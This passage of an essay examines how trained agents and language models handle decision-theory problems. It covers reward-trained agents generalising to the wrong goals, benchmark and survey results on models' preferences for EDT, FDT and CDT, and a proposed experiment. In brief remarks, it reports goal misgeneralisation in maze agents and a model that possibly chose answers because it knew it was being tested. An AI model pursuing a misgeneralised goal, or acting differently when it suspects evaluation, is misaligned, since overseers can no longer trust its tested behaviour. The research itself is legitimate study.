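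Suppose the system has a record of the coin's earlier tosses and, like the ideal predictor in Ortega's coin experiment, begins by treating every bias as equally likely. After 99 tails and no heads, it gives heads a probability of 1/101, which is the break-even point, so it will refuse after one more tail.

The re-estimating system has to use the earlier tosses as evidence while ignoring the toss Omega asks about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that selecting a policy while still conditioning on one's observations doesn't have the desired effect. A system that compares whole policies after conditioning on tails finds that paying costs $100 and earns nothing, so it refuses. When Omega returns with last week's toss, it isn't obvious whether that toss counts as past evidence or as part of the present request. Swindlers can also exploit re-estimation. If a stranger promises $10 million, the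 share of requests that must be genuine for paying to break even falls from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Macé and colleagues raise a similar worry, that an adversary could exploit an open-minded agent by choosing what to make it aware of.

Finally, the system could *maximise from the present observation*. After tails, paying the $100 only loses money, so it refuses at any odds. Training that selects for paying would have eliminated such a system unless it suspected that the request might be part of Omega's prediction. If it does suspect this, it values agreeing at 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50 when heads has a probability of 0.5%, and it refuses in the same cases as a re-estimating system. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need a predictor that never runs the system, such as one that relies on statistics about similar systems.

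| System | Fair coin, as in training | Heads known to be 0.5% | Stranger known to have no predictor | Fair coin, predictor known never to run the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays by habit | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Re-estimates and chooses a policy | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Maximises, and suspects it may be in the prediction | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Maximises, and is sure the request is real | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

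### What a model learns from ordinary tasks

Most training contains no predictors, so a model may face its first counterfactual mugging after deployment. One could expect it to update, choosing the action with the highest expected reward given its present observation. Updating gives the best policy on ordinary tasks, including pretraining, and takes less computation than comparing policies, so a network that learned to update on millions of tasks may do the same on a new one. Where training does include predictors, policy gradient on the model's own actions also pushes it toward updating.

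Ordinary tasks mainly teach a model to form accurate beliefs from its context, which both a re-estimating system and a maximising system need to do. The two differ only in how they use those beliefs, and on ordinary tasks they choose the same act. A model's skill at in-context learning is therefore not evidence that it is one rather than the other. Language models also learn from text in which people argue for paying Omega, and could imitate those arguments. How they answer such questions is a separate matter from what ordinary tasks have taught them.

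Ordinary training can also fail to teach a system to update. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. Peeking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. A hand-drawn map always shows the right enclosure, but the robot has to learn to read it. In the training zoos it can learn every map perfectly, so training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would have worked better.

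They tested the idea on pictures of clothing. An agent guesses the label of a picture, loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. When trained with a value-based method, the agent either labeled a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess every time. Two variants did better, one by guessing at random after a first mistake and the other by elimination. All three had the same score on the training pictures. An agent that has learned every training picture never guesses wrong in training, so J puts no weight on what it does after a wrong guess.

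The loss can be large. Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and the episode stops after 20 guesses. Repeating "shirt" loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, while switching to "coat" after a mistake loses 0.2. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent that can't remember its last guess does best by randomising in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. Here that means guessing "shirt" two thirds of the time, which loses about 0.8.

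They attribute the failure to hidden uncertainty. Many environments are consistent with the training data, and the agent doesn't know which of them it will face. They model a test as a game that starts with a random draw of one of these environments, weighted by how probable the training data make it. The agent isn't told which one was drawn. If the agent's initial beliefs are right, a policy's average score in this game equals its expected score on the test. The best policy generally learns from what happens during the episode. It may even act in a way that would be wrong in every one of the environments if the agent knew which it was in. For example, a robot that knew which zoo it was in could read the map and wouldn't need to peek, but peeking may be best for a robot that doesn't know.

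The best policy for the wider set of environments updates, while the best policy for the training pictures alone repeats its mistakes. Both are ex ante optimal, each for its own distribution, so an updateless agent could behave either way depending on its prior. The clothing agent ignored an obvious observation, which counts against the claim that ordinary tasks teach a system to maximise from its present observation.

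Ghosh and colleagues then tried to approximate the wider set by training four policies together, each on a different random resample of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with the combination of all four. On video games with 200 training levels each, this beat PPO, a standard policy gradient method, on new levels in three games out of four. In the fourth it matched PPO with less variation between runs. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below the untrained policy's, a drop the combined method avoided.

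Language models train on far more varied material than the clothing agent did, and much of it shows people noticing and correcting mistakes, so these models probably repeat wrong guesses less persistently. The narrower lesson for decision problems is that a model learns to respond to a kind of evidence only if training rewarded doing so, and ordinary tasks never reward asking what a predictor would have done had the coin landed heads.

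### Predicting what carries over

Many internal procedures may fit the same training record, but training might still favour some of them in a predictable way. The most systematic evidence concerns goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that doesn't distinguish two goals can produce a system that competently pursues the wrong one elsewhere, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports examples from small games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese, and when the cheese is in the corner, getting the cheese and going to the corner are the same task. On levels where the cheese was somewhere else, policies that failed to get it could still reach the corner.

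Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether one can predict a system's eventual goal from its training. They used PPO to train agents that see an image of an eight-by-eight maze containing an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1, and every other step gives −0.1. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and others did the same and then trained on a second object for another 3 million. This produced 108 agents, and they trained 190 more in mazes that could also contain a distracting object with no reward.

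A red cross is both red and a cross, so the reward doesn't determine whether an agent that learns to reach it will prefer a blue cross or a red ring. Brown and Young tested this by placing two objects in each maze. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on (one new colour and two new shapes), which made 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes per pair, and they recorded which object it reached first.

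The agents' preferences were fairly orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, and then predicted which object in each remaining pair the agent would choose more often. Excluding near-ties, they were right 89.73% of the time. The objects that agents pursued depended on their training.

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds.
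- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds.
- Early goals also got in the way of later ones. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

The researchers also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It gives each feature a weight and simulates how each stage of training would change the weights. The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million weights each. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, though its error was only slightly higher on held-out agents. When the researchers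 removed the outcome in which an agent reaches neither object, the model's accuracy was 79.03%.

This evidence weakens the claim that behaviour outside training is unpredictable. The reward did not determine the agents' preferences, but their networks and training histories did, in a way that a small model could mostly predict. If decision procedures behave like goals, a model trained mostly on ordinary tasks, with a few predictor problems late in training, should mostly keep the procedure it learned first. That would favour maximising from the present observation, if ordinary tasks teach that procedure.

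The analogy is loose, because a preference for crosses concerns which objects an agent pursues, while choosing a policy before looking at the coin is a way of reasoning about any object. Brown and Young also used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. They expect the importance of shape to be specific to image networks like theirs. A comparable experiment on decision procedures could train one group of models on ordinary tasks and then on counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, and a second group in the reverse order. Testing both groups with a 0.5% coin, a stranger without a predictor, and a predictor that never runs the model would show which of the three generalisations each had learned.

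## What deployed language models say and do in these problems

Most of what researchers know about language models in these problems comes from asking the models what they would do. A researcher describes Newcomb's problem in a prompt, for instance, and records which boxes the model says it would take. In a few experiments, models make choices in games where the points depend on what another player does. No published test seems to put a model through counterfactual mugging or Parfit's hitchhiker with anything real at stake, or to check whether a model that has promised to pay its rescuer still pays once it is safe. The nearest thing is the training of Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself, since the points there changed the model's weights. That training moved the model towards CDT.

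### Opinions about decision theory

DTBench, the 2024 benchmark by Oesterheld and colleagues, has capability questions and attitude questions. Capability questions, such as what EDT would recommend in a given scenario, have correct answers. In attitude questions, CDT and EDT usually recommend different acts, and the model has to say which it prefers.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores tended to prefer EDT's answers. This could happen if all models leaned equally towards EDT and the more capable ones made fewer mistakes in working out what it recommends. But a model's overall capability still predicted its attitude when they grouped the questions by scenario and controlled for how well each model had answered the capability questions about the same scenario.

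Anthropic has since rerun the benchmark on its own recent models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern, and also that models agreed with EDT more when they used more computation to reason before answering. The benchmark's developers looked for this second effect in their own data, but the data were too noisy to be very informative.

The correlation between capability and rejecting CDT's answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But for Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitudes just as well as capability does, so the data can't separate growing ability from anything else that Anthropic changed in its training over the same period.

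A high EDT score is weak evidence about whether a model updates, because EDT and FDT agree on nearly all of the benchmark's questions. Only a few questions, including versions of Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, distinguish theories that update from those that don't.

Anthropic looked for signs of FDT in the transcripts instead. In 102 of them, Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of these it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. FDT fits 100 of the 102 answers, while neither EDT nor CDT fits both groups.

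One of those 12 cases is *XOR blackmail*. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter asking for $100 million. It sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. A scandal costs the agent $150 million. Once the letter has arrived, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so EDT pays, expecting to lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But if scandals happen 10% of the time, a policy of refusing costs 0.1 × 150 = $15 million on average. A policy of paying costs the same $15 million for scandals, plus 0.9 × 100 = $90 million in payments. FDT therefore refuses, and Mythos 5 also refused. CDT refuses too, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. The case therefore separates FDT from EDT, but it doesn't separate an updateless agent from one that updates and follows CDT.

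There are two further problems with reading the 102 transcripts as evidence of FDT. Anthropic had no expert judgements of what FDT recommends on these questions, so the count relies on the model's own account of it. A model that settled on an answer first and then decided that FDT supported it would produce the same count. The transcripts also don't include counterfactual mugging, the case that matters most for updatelessness. FDT recommends paying there, while CDT and updating EDT recommend refusing, so the problem belongs in neither of the two groups that make up the 102 transcripts.

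An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, looks less like a follower of FDT. Cooper, who helped develop the benchmark, went through 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. On 13 of them, in Cooper's judgement, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all give the same answer, so Opus 4.7 was departing from all three. Updating makes a difference on only two of the 17. Cooper had set aside 16 more questions because they also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The benchmark scores this as an answer for CDT, but a model could give it without any view on decision theory.

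Models state their clearest preference when asked directly. In August 2026, the researchers who trained Kimi put their open question about the correct decision theory to two flagship models as well. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 of their answers. Fable 5 often added that it favoured the whole family of theories that grew out of discussions on LessWrong. An agent that acted on FDT would pay Omega, so both models endorsed an updateless theory.

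Such an endorsement may not reliably guide the model's other answers. In a separate informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when given no further instructions. It took one box after the tester told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. FDT recommends taking one box in both cases.

### A smaller prize in Newcomb's problem

An informal survey from early 2026 covered seven models, four from American companies (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). The surveyor asked each for its "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem. All seven chose one box.

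The surveyor then asked whether the answer would change if the closed box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Qwen declined to give a personal answer this time. Of the other six, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini still chose one box, but with much less confidence. The surveyor took the switch as a sign that those two models had been weighing amounts of money rather than following a principle.

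The arithmetic supports DeepSeek's choice to take both boxes, given its assumption that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99 on average, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. At that accuracy EDT, FDT and any updateless agent take both boxes, and taking one is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. If either model was answering by habit, it was Grok, which did the same calculation, got the same result and still took one box. With a predictor that never errs, taking one box is worth a dollar more, so the models that stayed with one box may have assumed a more accurate predictor than DeepSeek did.

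The survey can't support much more than that. The surveyor mostly asked each question once, queried two of the models through accounts that may have had personal settings, and had Claude summarise the replies. When ChatGPT answered the same question more than once, its stated confidence varied enough to reverse which of two problems it was more sure about. Unanimous one-boxing also doesn't show whether a model would pay Omega after tails.

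### Choices in games

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models choose in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all of the models defected essentially every time except the oldest, GPT-4o, which mixed its choices. When the prompt gave a score, the models' behavior differed greatly.

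- Six of them, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of its answers, and then less and less until it always defected.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, with a slight rise in cooperation as the score went up.

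These figures measure the models' choices, not their opinions. Two small models defected against a player that was supposedly identical to them, although their makers' larger flagship models endorse a theory that calls for cooperating with exact copies. Each figure comes from only ten answers, so a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Results of 0% or 100% are more reliable than the ones in between.

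The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why they chose as they did. A second model checked each piece of reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was a prominent justification for every model in every scenario, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will reach the same choice became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, as CDT does.

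Many models took the score b as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They also had to assume what the other player does otherwise, and most often they assumed defection. In the game that Kimi trained on, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gets 2. Under this assumption, cooperating is worth b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. A few models assumed that the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice to theirs. Defecting is then worth 2(1 − b), and cooperating is better only when b is above three quarters. Two models could therefore follow the same decision theory and still switch from defecting to cooperating at different scores.

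Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal definition. A policy that every player follows is in equilibrium if no player could raise their expected payoff by switching to another policy, assuming that each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise stays put. At b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which in a symmetric game is what Bell and colleagues call a ratifiable policy. At b = 1 the only equilibria are the policies with the highest J, which earn the most when everybody follows them. Raising b from 0 to 1 thus replaces the standard met by the policies that ordinary reinforcement learning settles on with the ex ante standard. They propose the definition as a description of how models behave, and they find that models fit it better when they reason for longer.

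Other results suggest that the models respond to the wording as much as to the logic. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were pure noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt gave a measure of difference instead of similarity, though the information was the same. To separate reasoning from memorised patterns, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs and action names in repeated games of prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. They found similar limits, as the models had trouble adjusting to the new incentives.

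### Where the answers might come from

The first candidate is human writing about decision theory, which models read in pretraining and clearly know. In the XOR blackmail transcript, Mythos 5 named the problem and the paper it came from, recalled that the paper argues for refusing to pay, and concluded that the expected answer was no. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have chosen this partly because it knew it was being tested. Early in its training against copies, Kimi reasoned that such puzzles are usually designed to elicit cooperation, and then cooperated.

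If models are repeating what people have written, they are repeating LessWrong users more than philosophers. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 31% favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking both. Among the 48 decision theorists surveyed, 21% favoured one box and 73% both. A 2013 survey on LessWrong found one-boxing about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and the models also favour it. According to Northeastern University, the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 questionnaire to a range of models and found that they often agreed with each other where philosophers did not. Models from rival companies learn from much the same web pages, which would explain why Fable 5 and Sol give the same answer. It would not explain why stronger models lean further away from CDT than weaker ones that read similar text. Stronger models may follow the arguments better, or newer models may have read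 more recent discussions, in which FDT is more prominent.

Developers may also have shaped the answers, either deliberately or as a side effect of shaping something else. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character the company wants its models to have, plays a central part in their training. One reviewer who is convinced of FDT regretted that the document never explicitly discusses the theory. In most of it, Anthropic asks for good judgement in each case rather than fixed rules, which is closer to choosing the best act after seeing the situation than to following a policy chosen beforehand.

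Part of Anthropic's reasoning about rules has an updateless form. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense in certain conditions, one of which is that people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. An updateless agent refuses blackmail for the same reason. Suppose that once a user has made a threat, giving in does 2 units of harm and holding firm does 5. A model that judged each threat separately would give in every time. But if a model that gives in receives threats in 30% of its conversations, and a model that never gives in receives them in 1%, the average harm per conversation is 0.6 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

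An instruction to treat each reply as a policy for everyone who might send the same message would not have the same effect, although it sounds more like updateless decision theory. Suppose 1,000 people send an identical question about dangerous household chemicals. Of these, 999 gain 1 unit each from a full answer, and one uses it to do 50 units of damage. Answering is the better policy, by 949 units. An agent that updates on the message reaches the same conclusion, because it weights the two kinds of sender in the same 999-to-1 ratio when it estimates who is writing. All of the senders produce the same history, so the two calculations can differ only if the reply changes who writes in future, as it does with threats.

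Shaping can also work indirectly. Anthropic says that training on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on Claude's understanding of itself. A model trained to be honest and keep its word might come to prefer a theory that recommends paying the rescuer in Parfit's hitchhiker, even if nobody taught it decision theory. This would fit the tighter trend among Anthropic's models. But Sol comes from a different company and chose FDT just as consistently, so Anthropic's guidance can't be the whole explanation.

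Of the three explanations, selection by reward is the hardest to reconcile with newer models' move away from CDT. Policy gradient on a model's own actions favours CDT wherever rewards depend on the policy, and Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning might push models toward CDT. Yet newer models have generally had more reinforcement learning. Shared rewards could push models away from CDT, but nobody has published evidence that they do. Reward might also act indirectly, by making models better at reasoning and so more easily persuaded by arguments in their pretraining text. On present evidence, the text models are trained on explains the most, and no result requires the models to have been selected for doing well against predictors.

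### An experiment to separate the explanations

Counterfactual mugging is unusually easy to test on language models, because a researcher can play Omega honestly. The researcher only needs to make the tails request in 400 separate conversations, record how often the model agrees, and pay out after heads with that probability. With 400 answers, the standard error of the agreement rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

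The experiment needs a model released in both a *base* version, which has only been pretrained, and a *chat* version, which has had the full training. The researcher would give the chat version the job of completing as many delivery orders as it can with a limited number of slots. Each morning, a coin toss would decide whether the depot asks for x slots or offers y slots, and the offer would depend on whether the model would have agreed to the request. The amounts would vary daily, so that agreeing is sometimes the better policy and sometimes the worse one.

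The researcher would then train two copies of the chat version on this job. One copy gets credit only for its answers to real requests. The other also gets credit for its answers to the predictor, which asks in the same format as the real requests. With x = 10 and y = 30, the average push towards agreeing is −½ × 10 = −5 for the first copy and ½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = +10 for the second, so on days like that the first should learn to refuse and the second to agree.

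Afterwards the researcher would stop all training and test every version in four ways.

1. The original story of Omega and the $100.
2. The same problem in settings that no model has read about, such as a library's loan system, without the words "coin" or "predictor".
3. Both of these with heads 20% of the time. With x = 10 and y = 30, agreeing is then worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 slots, so the best policy is to refuse.
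4. The open question of which decision theory is correct.

| Source of today's answers | Base and chat versions, before extra training | Heads 20% of the time | The two trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Both pay Omega, and both pay less often in unfamiliar settings | Still pay Omega, because the familiar story ends with paying | Differ on the delivery job, but both still pay Omega and favour FDT |
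| Shaping by the developer | Only the chat version pays, in every setting | Pays if the developer taught a rule, refuses if it taught judgement | Differ on the delivery job, but return to the developer's answer elsewhere |
| Selection by reward | Only the chat version pays, in every setting | Pays out of habit, unless its training varied the odds | Differ in every setting, and perhaps in the theory they favour |

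The first column separates text from the other two explanations, and the last column separates shaping from reward. The result could well be a mixture. Kimi's turn towards CDT shows that reward can change a model's stated theory, although Kimi's opinions were initially less settled than those of Fable 5 and Sol. Because a base version has only learned to continue text, it doesn't reliably answer questions, and the researcher would have to set the problem inside a document, such as a log of the agent's earlier decisions.

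If the second copy pays in unfamiliar settings, the researcher could repeat the test with a truthful statement that the forecast came from records of other models, so that the request can't be part of the prediction. The researcher would also have to keep the new settings unpublished until the tests were over, because they would otherwise end up in the next generation of models' pretraining data.
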